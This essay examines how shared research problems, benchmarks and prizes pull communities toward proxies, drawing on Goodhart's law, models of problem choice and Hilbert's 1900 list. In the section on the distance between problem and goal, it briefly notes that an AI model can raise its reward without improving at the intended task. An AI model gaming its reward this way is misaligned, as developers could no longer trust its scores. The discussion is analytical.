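# How Organizing Problems Steer Research Communities Toward Hard Goals or Easy Proxies

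## What organizing problems are and how to judge their effect

An organizing problem is a shared question or task that many researchers use to decide what to work on and what counts as progress. Examples include open conjectures in mathematics, prize competitions in engineering, and public test sets with a ranking of the best scores in machine learning. Whoever sets such a problem usually has a larger goal, and a community can solve the problem without getting much closer to that goal.

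Some organizing problems are very definite. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. This function starts from the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to values of s where the sum has no finite value. The hypothesis is that every zero of the function, apart from those at the negative even integers, has real part exactly 1/2. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written programs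 checked the proof.

The request "make AI safe" leaves open which systems it covers, whom they should be safe for, and what anyone would have to observe before declaring the work finished. AI alignment is the field built around a somewhat narrower request, which is to get AI systems to do what their developers or users intend, or to act on values that people would endorse. It has no agreed test of success, because researchers mean different things by "alignment" and because results alone do not show whether a system is aligned. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes, among other uses, a system that reliably carries out its tasks from a language model whose visible behavior developers have adjusted to match what users want. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned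 one may happen to cause none.

Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six requirements that people had proposed for a "well structured" problem. The first was a definite criterion for testing any solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Proving a theorem in formal logic meets that requirement if one has a proof checker, but designing a house does not. Simon thought that nearly all problems the world presents are ill structured, and that they become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver. Whoever does this has to choose what to keep and what to leave out.

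### The basic terms

A *framing* is a description of what a field is trying to achieve. It shapes which problems look central, but nobody can solve it. "Machines should be able to see" is a framing, and "say which digit is in this picture" is an organizing problem made from it.

The *long-run goal* is the outcome people hoped to achieve by posing the problem. For a flood-forecasting contest, it might be fewer drownings. A *proxy* is something measurable or solvable that stands in for that goal. Simon's discussion of chess contains an example. A best move exists in principle, but no program of the time could compute it, so programmers substituted a formula that scored positions approximately. A program could find the move that maximized the formula and still lose the game.

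A *benchmark* is a fixed task, dataset and metric used to score competing methods. In MNIST, one of the best known, the task is to identify handwritten digits in small grayscale images. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four parts of this type of benchmark: a learning problem, data split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The arrangement descends from the common task framework, in which a referee scores entries on hidden data. Current methods identify about 99.87% of the MNIST digits correctly, and researchers now consider the benchmark too easy to be of much use.

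*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people optimize for it. If a ministry ranks police forces by the share of crimes they solve, a force can climb the ranking by not recording crimes that are hard to solve. Theorists have since worked out several formal variants.

### Uptake, progress and transfer

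One can judge an organizing problem by asking whether researchers took it up, whether they made progress on it as stated, and whether that progress carried over to the long-run goal. *Uptake*, the movement of people, money and papers toward the problem, is the easiest of the three to count. Progress on the problem as stated is easy to establish when the problem came with a test. Most of the disputes are about *transfer*, the degree to which progress on the stated problem is also progress on the goal.

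A problem can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. In 2017 the organizers of the Fragile Families Challenge asked entrants to predict six outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds, such as school grades and material hardship, from a long-running survey of more than 4,200 families. Uptake was good, with 160 models submitted. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best models reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a parent's lay-off. Researchers thus made little progress, but they may still have learned something. Some social scientists took the result as a sign that life outcomes are hard to predict at all. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that to draw this conclusion, researchers must first rule out other explanations, such as too small a sample or a survey that missed the features that matter.

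An invented case shows the opposite pattern, in which a problem does well on the first two counts but fails on transfer. Suppose a foundation wants to reduce drownings when a river floods. It offers a yearly award for the best one-day-ahead forecast of the water level at one gauge, and it publishes thirty years of readings. Within three years, two hundred teams have entered and the typical error has fallen from 40 centimeters to 6. But the gauge is just below a dam, and the winning teams have discovered that the dam's release schedule predicts the level there better than rainfall does. Most of the drownings happen on tributaries with no dam or gauge, where the new forecasts are no better than the old ones.

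Before the award existed, a team that forecast well at the gauge generally forecast well elsewhere too, because both required an understanding of rain and soil. Competition for the award broke that link, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. Transfer can also fail without Goodhart's law. If the teams had produced excellent forecasts for every tributary but the villagers had kept ignoring flood warnings, the measure would have remained sound and the number of drownings would not have changed.

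Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to find where such a chain breaks. They write the reasoning as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with further assumptions A. The most modest inference is generalization, from the test data to new data of the same kind. It holds for the flood teams, who will do well at the same gauge next year. Extrapolation to other benchmarks and conceptualization to the task in general both fail because of the dam timetable. A still broader inference is that acting on the predictions serves its purpose, and it fails when villagers ignore the warnings. Each inference needs its own assumptions, and evidence for an earlier one does not carry over to the next.

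Even the Riemann hypothesis has led to a dispute over transfer. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians want proofs that people can grasp and share, and that the AI proofs of 2026 do not provide this. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge, who made the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, released no explanation in ordinary language and put the true length at about 60,000 pages. These objections concern whether settling the conjecture has also advanced the understanding of numbers, which is why many mathematicians cared about it, not whether the proof is correct. Weeks after the release, it is surely too early to judge whether that understanding has advanced, and others may yet extract the ideas from the code.

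### Four ways in which problems differ

Problems differ in how precisely they define success. Kuhn (1962), in *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, compared ordinary research to jigsaw puzzles. The solver must use all the pieces, plain side down, and interlock them without forcing, rather than just make a picture from them. A puzzle must also have a solution, so Kuhn thought that a cure for cancer or a lasting peace is often not a puzzle. In his account, scientists concentrate on problems that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving, and a community may reject socially important questions that it cannot state as puzzles. If so, researchers should be more likely to take up a precisely defined problem, whether or not it matters much. Kuhn based his account on episodes from the history of the physical sciences and did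 not measure how often this happens.

How easily a solution can be checked is separate from how precisely the problem is defined. In chess, "best move" had an exact meaning long before anyone could verify one in practice. Using Lean, volunteers needed about a day to check a proof that no person could have read. An architect waits much longer to learn whether a design works. Simon remarks that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and that drawings and models fall far short of predicting how a real building will behave. When checking is easy, outsiders can compete on equal terms and everyone learns quickly from failure. But people can also try thousands of variations against the test, and with enough variations somebody will find a solution like the dam timetable.

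Another factor is the distance between the problem and the goal. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) describes how this distance disappears when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides success, because passing the test is then the same as achieving the desired outcome. It treats the distance as the main difficulty in alignment, since a model can get better at earning its reward without getting better at the task its developers had in mind. The distance also depends on whose goal it is. A 60,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis would achieve the goal of someone who wants to know whether it is true, but may leave someone who wants to understand why it is true far from theirs.

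Lastly, problems differ in whether they can be revised. A conjecture stays fixed, which can be a strength. Kuhn recounts that scientists failed through the first half of the eighteenth century to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. A few proposed altering the law of gravitation at short distances, which would have replaced the puzzle with a different one. The rest kept to the rules, and in 1750 one of them found out how to apply the laws successfully. But keeping to the rules helps only if the rules were good. In *Research Hamming Questions*, a set of prompts for researchers, Wentworth observes that until a field finds the right formulation of a central concept, it has to use improvised proxies, which do not quite generalize as people expect. If the field builds its problem on such a proxy and cannot revise it, researchers have to keep working with that early formulation.

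Revision is also risky, because people who can change the target after seeing the results can always claim success. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* makes this complaint about "intention" as a standard for AI systems, because people can easily reconstruct after the fact what a system was supposed to do. It proposes judging an action by what was knowable at the time, as courts do for negligence. Contest organizers can do the same by revising the target only between rounds. The foundation in the flood example could add three gauges on the tributaries next year.

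These properties conflict. "Make AI safe" is as close to the goal as a problem can be because it is little more than the goal restated, but for the same reason it has no precise test and no easy way to check a solution. Turning it into a problem with a score means moving it further from the goal.

### What the evidence can show

Most of what people believe about organizing problems comes from the famous ones, which became famous because they worked. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery by Formulating Grand Scientific Challenges* (2012) is typical in citing the "great success" of David Hilbert's list of mathematical problems as the inspiration for similar lists in other fields. If scientists had drawn up 200 such lists, of which 10 proved fruitful, and historians remembered only those 10 and two notable failures, a reader of the histories would put the success rate at 10 in 12, when the true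 rate was 10 in 200. Statisticians call this survivorship bias, and more histories of famous lists would not reduce it.

The other difficulty is that we rarely know what a field would have done without the problem. Since 1994 biologists have run CASP, a recurring contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, and in 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for models that far outperformed all earlier methods on it. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites CASP as a demonstration of what a shared problem can do for a community, and it may be one. But the US National Institutes of Health also funded the contest steadily for three decades, during which the public archive of known protein structures grew many times over and deep learning arrived from other fields. We can't observe how protein science would have developed with the same money, data and algorithms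 but no contest. We also don't know what other work the entrants gave up to compete, which should count in judging the contest's effect.

The available kinds of evidence avoid these two difficulties to different degrees. Formal models avoid both, in a sense, because a theorist can add or remove the organizing problem and compare the results. They show that certain incentives are enough to push researchers toward hard or easy work under the models' assumptions, but not how often real fields meet those assumptions. The history of mathematics covers the longest periods, sometimes more than a century between a problem and its consequences, but it is the most affected by survivorship bias.

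Prize competitions leave better records because the organizers announce the target in advance and count the entries, including those for prizes that nobody won. Statisticians can sometimes compare fields or years with and without a prize, but it is hard to decide what to compare. *Outcome-Driven Open Innovation at NASA* (2018) acknowledges that the agency's challenges produce such varied results that a common set of performance measures is hard to devise. It adds that identifying and defining the problem can be the most difficult step.

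Sociologists and bibliometricians can track uptake closely by counting papers, citations and dataset use. These counts show when a community crowds onto a few benchmarks, but not whether the crowding was a mistake. Testing transfer requires audits, in which researchers take methods that scored well on a benchmark and try them on fresh data or a related task. An audit is the closest thing to a direct test, but it can only check another outcome that someone can measure. In the flood example, an auditor could install a second gauge and show within a season that the teams' methods don't transfer to it, but learning whether fewer people drown would take years of floods.

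## Formal models of why researchers choose hard or easy problems

Formal models of problem choice use assumptions about what researchers want and know to derive how they will distribute themselves across problems. Economists have long had such models for workers and firms. Philosophers began building them for science around 1990, at first to study how a community should divide itself between rival approaches to a single problem.

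### Credit and the division of labor

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance, so every rational chemist chooses it. In the story, only model-building would have worked, so the chemists still haven't found the structure.

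Kitcher gives each of two methods a return function, which is the chance that the method finds the answer if n people use it. This chance rises with n and levels off at some ceiling. He assumes that all the scientists know these functions, that everyone can recognize a correct answer, and, to keep the algebra short, that the two methods cannot both succeed. In the simplest version, the chance is p(1 − e^(−cn)), where p is the ceiling and c determines how quickly the chance approaches it as n grows.

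Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 chemists, c = 0.1, and the ceilings are 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building. If all 100 choose crystallography, the community succeeds with probability 0.60. The best split, about 53 to 47, raises this to 0.894. Now suppose that the chemists care only about a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A chemist's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so crystallography becomes less attractive as more chemists choose it. The chemists stop switching at 68 to 32, where the community succeeds with probability 0.887, almost as high as under the best split and much higher than if high-minded chemists all chose the best method.

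This good result depends on the first few people making a difference. Kitcher also considers methods that yield almost nothing until a critical mass has gathered. In an example with the same ceilings, each method needs 30 people to reach its ceiling, and the first few add little. If all 100 chemists use crystallography, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. One who left alone to build models would have about a 0.1% chance, so nobody leaves. If ten left together, each would have about a 0.8% chance, and others would then gain by following. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who switches methods and takes the graduate students along. An organizing problem might have the same effect without a boss, by giving many people a reason to switch at the same time. This seems to me the best theoretical argument for having one when the long-run goal is hard.

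Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), extended the argument to the rule science actually uses, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens treats this rule as a way of distributing researchers across research programs to benefit society most.

Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, doubted that scientists know what everyone else in their field is working on, and tested how limiting this knowledge changes which projects they choose. They placed 500 simulated scientists on a surface of 35 by 35 units and gave them a choice of two projects with equal payoffs and equal maximum chances of success. The second project was harder because it needed more people to reach its maximum. Each scientist could see only colleagues within a set radius, and chose the project where an extra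 person seemed to add most to the expected payoff. At a radius of about 24 units, everyone saw everyone, and the split between projects matched the earlier theory. At 12 units or less, a majority worked on the easier project, and below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one.

This happens because a scientist who sees only a few colleagues assumes the field is nearly empty, and in a nearly empty field an extra person adds more to the easy project. These runs rewarded scientists for their marginal contribution, one of the schemes Strevens analyzed, rather than for coming first. Still, they show that people can abandon a hard problem without being lazy or timid, because they can't see how crowded the easy one is.

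Other critics accept that credit steers researchers but dispute where it steers them. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments, since the second person to find something gets little or no credit. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) points out that credit also depends on how news of a discovery spreads through a community, which can put some scientists at a disadvantage.

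### When a community agrees too early

Kitcher's chemists know the prospects of each method before they start. In the philosopher Kevin Zollman's 2007 and 2010 models, scientists learn the prospects as they go, and only for methods that somebody is using. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the setup with doctors choosing between an old drug and a new one. The old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.

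Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug and prescribes whichever drug looks better. After each round, the doctors update their confidence by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If an unlucky run of results convinces everyone that the old drug is better, nobody prescribes the new one, so the doctors never get the evidence that would correct their mistake.

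Zollman compared networks in which every doctor sees all results with networks in which each doctor hears from only two neighbors. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but settled on the worse drug more often. In the sparse networks, a bad batch of data reached only a few doctors, and the others kept testing. Stubbornness can have the same effect, because people who start with firm opinions also keep testing longer. But a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree.

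Rosenstock and colleagues then varied the better option's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the group size from 4 to 100 people, and the batch size from 1 to 6,000 trials, running at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. Sparse networks did better only when there were few researchers, little data per round and a very small difference between the options. Otherwise, they just slowed everyone down. Hard problems may well have all three features, but researchers can't easily tell whether the problems in their own field do.

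The historical example most often used to illustrate this model has also been challenged. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, using a stain unsuited to detecting the relevant kind. Bacteria later turned out to be the major cause of peptic ulcers, and philosophers including Zollman blamed the thirty-year delay in recognizing this on the wide circulation of Palmer's result. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's report and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier attempts to link particular bacteria to ulcers had failed to replicate, and surgery to reduce stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other historical cases of harm from too much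 communication will be hard to find.

A narrower point about lock-in survives, because it requires only that people stop gathering evidence about options they have given up. A public leaderboard comes close to Zollman's fully connected network, since every entrant sees every score at once, and critics of machine learning's concentration on deep learning worry about similar lock-in. Zollman's result is compatible with Muldoon and Weisberg's, even though scientists see too much in his model and too little in theirs, because the two models vary different kinds of information. Muldoon and Weisberg varied what scientists knew about who was working on what, whereas Zollman varied what they knew about one another's findings. A community could want its members to know exactly who is working on what and still want them to be somewhat reluctant to act on early findings.

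### Rewards for the measurable task

In all these models, scientists earn credit for real success. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who can observe only part of what matters. Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

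In the central result, Holmstrom and Milgrom model a contractor remodeling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's care and attention to detail, and a job done with no care is worth nothing to the owner. The contractor can move effort freely between the two and is content to work a certain number of hours for a flat fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, among contracts that combine a fixed payment with a bonus proportional to measured performance, the best one sets the bonus to zero.

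The proof compares three payment schemes. With a flat fee, the contractor will divide their hours however the owner asks, so both tasks get done. With any bonus for speed, however small, an hour spent on speed always pays better than an hour spent on care, so care drops to zero and the job becomes worthless. With a penalty for speed, the contractor neglects speed and works less overall. The result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

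Most jobs are less extreme, and for the teachers Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best rate of reward on test scores:

(B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, respectively. C11 and C22 measure how steeply the personal cost of each kind of effort rises, and C12 measures how much effort on one raises the personal cost of the other. The denominator lowers the reward when test scores are noisy (σ²) and teachers dislike risk (r). The numerator matters more here. If the two tasks compete for a teacher's time, C12 is positive and the best reward shrinks, and it can fall below zero even when the test measures basic skills perfectly. If teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, C12 is negative and the best reward grows.

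Whether a benchmark or a prize draws effort away from a long-run goal therefore depends on whether the two kinds of work compete or help each other, which is an empirical question for each field. The formula also assumes an employer who knows what both tasks are worth and sets one rate of pay, but researchers answer to universities, funders, journals and colleagues, none of whom can abolish the bonus alone.

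As another remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest, with weak incentives. A research field could do something similar by letting some people compete for a prize while paying others a salary that doesn't depend on it.

### How a proxy comes apart from its goal

The multitask model explains why effort shifts toward a measure, but not what then happens to the measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with skill, so the tallest candidates will usually be less skilled than their height suggests. A coach who knows the strength of the correlation can correct for this. For instance, if a score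 is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow the same bell curve centered on zero, an entry's expected quality is half its score.

The extremal kind is more dangerous because the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at extreme values. Some of the tallest people ever recorded had illnesses that made walking hard, and a coach could not have learned this from players of ordinary height. *Embedded Agency* stresses that such a change may come with little or no warning.

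The other two kinds arise when someone acts on the measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines causal Goodhart as the case where the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy may not change the goal. For example, thick-soled shoes make a team taller but don't make it play better. In adversarial Goodhart, other people game the proxy for their own ends, such as players who lie about their height to get on the team.

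In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied how the correlation between a measure and its goal changes as optimization of the measure becomes extreme. They found that it depends on how often the gap between the two is very large. They call the case weak when optimizing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, and strong when it becomes harmful. Harm is more likely when the gap has a long-tailed distribution, in which enormous discrepancies are rare but not negligible.

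Working on a proxy can advance a goal faster than working on the goal directly if fast feedback makes up for the smaller progress per step. Suppose direct work yields b units of real progress per unit of effort. A step on the proxy yields only a units, but fast feedback lets researchers take k steps for the same effort, so proxy work yields ka units. The proxy is the better choice when ka > b, even for someone who cares only about the goal. With illustrative values of b = 1 and k = 4, which are not estimates for any real field, the break-even point is a = 0.25. A proxy with a = 0.3 yields 1.2 units and is better than direct work, while one with a = 0.2 yields 0.8 and is worse.

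Now suppose *a* falls as people optimize the proxy, declining in a straight line from 0.3 to zero over 100 units of effort. After about 17 units it reaches 0.25, and from then on another unit of effort would produce more real progress in direct work. But researchers who judge the proxy by its average return so far will prefer it until about 33 units, roughly twice as long as they should. Those who watch only the score will see no reason to stop, because it keeps rising by four steps per unit of effort. If they put all 100 units into the proxy, they will make 60 units of real progress, compared with 100 from direct work.

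The mechanism determines how *a* falls. Regressional Goodhart makes *a* smaller than it first appears, but a single correction may be enough. Under extremal Goodhart, *a* may hold steady for years and then collapse. Gaming makes *a* fall faster as the reward for a high score grows. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak case, *a* falls to zero. In their strong case, it falls below zero, so each further step undoes earlier progress.

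The other two quantities can change too. Working on the proxy may teach researchers things that raise b, which is a serious reason to start with the proxy. When direct work needs a critical mass of researchers, as in Kitcher's second version, b may be close to zero for a lone researcher and well above ka for a group of thirty.

People may also give k too much weight. In *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) define an idea's pursuitworthiness as its expected value for knowledge minus the expected practical cost of pursuing it. A faster method lowers the cost and can justify work that was not worth doing before. But they warn that speed and ease can also make scientists overrate an idea, which they call an illusion of pursuitworthiness.

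### Kuhn, Lakatos and Polanyi as rival predictions

Philosophers argued about problem choice well before these models existed, and three of them can be read as making different predictions. Kuhn's account of puzzle-solving implies that scientists will concentrate on a well-posed problem, even if its *a* is small, until failures inside the accepted framework become too many to ignore.

Imre Lakatos, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), thought that scientists had better grounds for staying with a research program or leaving it. He defined a research program as a series of theories that share a protected core. A program is progressive if its changes lead to predictions of new facts and some of these come true, as when Newtonian astronomers predicted the return of Halley's comet. It is degenerating if its defenders only adjust it to facts that others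 have already found. If scientists behave as Lakatos thought reasonable, they should drift away from a proxy once success on it stops predicting anything new, even if scores are still rising. But he set no deadline, and he accepted that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating program in the hope that it recovers. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit forbids nothing. The lack of a limit also makes it hard to refute the prediction that scientists will drift away from such a proxy.

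Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, was mainly concerned with who should choose research problems. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he described helpers assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. They do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond to the pieces the others fit. A central authority, he argued, would limit the group to what the person in charge could do alone. Polanyi's view implies that scientists left to themselves will spread over problems sensibly, and that a problem imposed from above will draw them away from better ones. The physicist Alvin Weinberg replied in the same decade that choices between whole fields need standards from outside those fields. Roy (1984), in *Alternatives to Review by Peers*, credits their papers with opening the debate on "scientific choice" and separates the choice among subfields from the choice among people to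 do the work.

The models give Polanyi only partial support. Kitcher's prize-seekers organize themselves without a director, but they can get stuck when an approach needs a critical mass of researchers. Polanyi's helpers also have to be "in sight of" one another, and Muldoon and Weisberg's simulated scientists left the harder project when they were not. Kuhn's prediction fits easily with the multitask model if solving puzzles is how researchers advance their careers. None of the models includes scientists who track novel predictions as Lakatos recommended, so they don't test his view.

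### Searching without an objective

A more radical view is that pursuing a hard goal directly can be the wrong way to reach it, even when no rewards or rivals distort the work. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested a version of this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze, using two methods to select which networks would reproduce. One method selected the networks whose robots finished closest to the goal. The other, which they called novelty search, selected those whose robots finished somewhere earlier robots had not.

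In the harder of two mazes, the direct line to the goal led into dead ends, so a robot had to move away from the goal to reach it. Distance to the goal was therefore a misleading proxy for most of the route. The search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, no better than choosing parents at random, which solved it in 4. Novelty search solved it in 39. In the easier maze, both novelty search and the search that rewarded closeness succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

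The robots had only a small, walled area to explore, and anything that keeps visiting new places in such an area will eventually reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, so that robots could wander off without limit, novelty search rarely succeeded and its advantage largely disappeared. Scientists have far more ways of doing something new than any maze offers, and most of them lead nowhere useful, so the maze result does not show that scientists should follow whatever is new and interesting.

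Lehman and Stanley also had to decide what counted as new. They chose the robot's final position, which is closely related to solving a maze. If they had chosen, say, the number of times the robot turned left, the search might have produced endless novelty and few solutions. Finally, each trial took only a moment of computing time, and a successful run on the hard maze took tens of thousands of trials, while a researcher has perhaps a few dozen projects in a career. The experiments show that a plausible measure of progress can be worse than no measure at all, but they don't show how often research problems resemble the hard maze.

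### What scientists choose and what it earns them

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans studied the choices researchers actually made. They used millions of biomedical abstracts from the MEDLINE database to build a network linking chemicals that appeared in the same abstract. They then classified papers by what they added to the network. They counted a paper as innovation if it introduced a new chemical or linked two known chemicals for the first time, and as tradition if it further explored existing links.

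Innovative strategies were rare, and the mix of strategies changed little over the decades. An innovative paper was more likely than a conservative one to become highly cited. But the estimated gain in citations did not make up for the greater risk of ending up with nothing to publish, so a scientist who wanted the most citations on average would do better with a conservative strategy.

The simplest credit models have trouble explaining this result. In Kitcher's equilibrium, nobody can gain by switching approaches, so the average rewards of the two should be about equal. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans instead found a lasting difference in favor of tradition, which raises the question of why anybody innovates. They also found that innovative work was more common among winners of major prizes. Their explanation is that some scientists occasionally gamble on extraordinary success despite the poor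 average return. This preserves part of Kitcher's idea, since ambition does lead some people to take the risky option, but the finding gives no reason to think that the right number do.

The pattern fits Kuhn's prediction better, and it fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's if publications are the measurable task. MEDLINE contains only published work, so Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans could not count failed projects and had to infer the risk of failure. Newness is a poor guide to difficulty. A chemist can add an obscure compound to the network in an afternoon, while a team's twenty years of work on one well-known protein would count as traditional. The study is therefore good evidence that biomedical scientists avoid risk, but weaker evidence that they avoid hard problems.

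## The historical record of famous problem lists in mathematics

In 1900, David Hilbert, a professor at Göttingen, drew up the most famous list of problems in mathematics. A problem's value can take a century to become clear, and the list is now old enough to judge. Survivorship bias makes it a poor guide to how often such lists succeed, but Hilbert named all 23 problems in advance, so one can count the failures as well as the successes.

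### Hilbert's lecture

When Hilbert was invited to address the Second International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris, he asked his friends what to talk about. In a reply quoted by the historian of mathematics Jeremy Gray, Hermann Minkowski said that a look at the problems of the future would be "most alluring" and that people might still discuss such a speech decades later.

Hilbert's speech drew little reaction. According to *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* (Grattan-Guinness, 2000), he spoke on the morning of August 8 in the section on bibliography and history, not in a plenary session. For lack of time, he presented only 10 of the problems. Charlotte Angas Scott, who covered the congress for American mathematicians, reported "a rather desultory discussion" afterward. In one of the two comments, Giuseppe Peano said that his colleagues in Italy had already essentially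 solved the 2nd problem. The full list spread in print, though the reviewer for a German journal left out three of the problems.

The published text of Hilbert's *Mathematical Problems* (1900) begins with what makes a problem good. Hilbert wanted a problem to be clear and easy to grasp, because "the complicated repels us", and hard enough to entice mathematicians, but not so inaccessible that their efforts are futile. These criteria mostly concern uptake, since they describe what attracts people to a problem and keeps them working on it. On transfer, Hilbert asked that a problem be a guidepost to hidden truths, but he admitted that a problem's value is often impossible to judge beforehand because it depends on what science eventually gains from it.

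One of Hilbert's examples was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Hilbert called the problem "apparently unimportant" but said it had led Ernst Kummer to invent ideal numbers. These restore unique prime factorization in some number systems larger than the integers where it fails. If one adds √−5 to the integers, for instance, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Kummer's idea became central to number theory and spread well beyond it. The historian Harold Edwards later argued that Kummer had cared more about the higher reciprocity laws than about Fermat's Last Theorem, so Hilbert may have given the famous problem too much credit.

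Hilbert also thought that people who look for methods without a definite problem in mind mostly look in vain. Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments suggest nearly the opposite. Hilbert advised mathematicians who were stuck on a problem to look for easier problems that nobody had fully solved, and to solve them with concepts that generalize. He therefore approved of working on a proxy, as long as the ideas in the solution could carry over to the harder problem.

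Grattan-Guinness describes several omissions from Hilbert's list. Hilbert discussed Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem, on the motion of three bodies under gravity, in his opening remarks but put neither on the list. He proposed no real problem in numerical mathematics, and he left electromagnetism, then a major area of mathematical research, out of his treatment of physics. He largely overlooked the achievements of Italian geometers, apparently because he had trouble reading Italian. Matrix theory, mathematical statistics and mathematical logic are also missing, but few mathematicians in 1900 regarded them as subjects. A stranger omission is the use of set theory in analysis, which soon grew into functional analysis and which Hilbert himself worked on intensively between 1903 and 1910.

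### What became of the problems

In his 3rd problem, Hilbert asked whether one can cut any solid with flat faces into pieces and rearrange them into any other such solid of the same volume, as one can with polygons of the same area. If so, geometers could explain volume by cutting and pasting alone, without limits or infinite processes. His student Max Dehn showed in 1900, before the written lecture had appeared, that the answer is no. Dehn used the lengths of a solid's edges, and the angles at which its faces meet there, to define a quantity that cutting and reassembling cannot change. This quantity is zero for a cube but not for a regular tetrahedron, so no set of pieces can turn one into the other. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* adds that somebody had solved the problem before Hilbert stated it, but had not published the solution. Dehn's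 answer also settled the broader question about explaining volume, but the problem had little time to organize a field because one student solved it within a few months.

The 10th problem took seventy years to solve. Hilbert asked for a procedure that would determine whether any given Diophantine equation, a polynomial equation such as x² + y² = 5, has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians could have recognized such a procedure without a general definition of "procedure", but they needed one to prove that none exists, because the proof had to cover every possible procedure. Nobody had such a definition in 1900. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied definitions in the 1930s while working on a different question, whether a procedure can decide which statements of formal logic are provable.

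The theory of computation then gave examples of sets of numbers that a program can list one by one, although no program can determine in every case whether a given number belongs to the set. In 1970 the Soviet mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by others, that Diophantine equations can represent every such set. A procedure of the kind Hilbert wanted would therefore decide questions that no program can decide, so it cannot exist. Hilbert had allowed for this kind of outcome, since he counted a proof of impossibility as a full solution and cited the squaring of the circle as an example. The 10th problem was exact enough to need no revision for seventy years, but solving it required a concept from the theory of computation.

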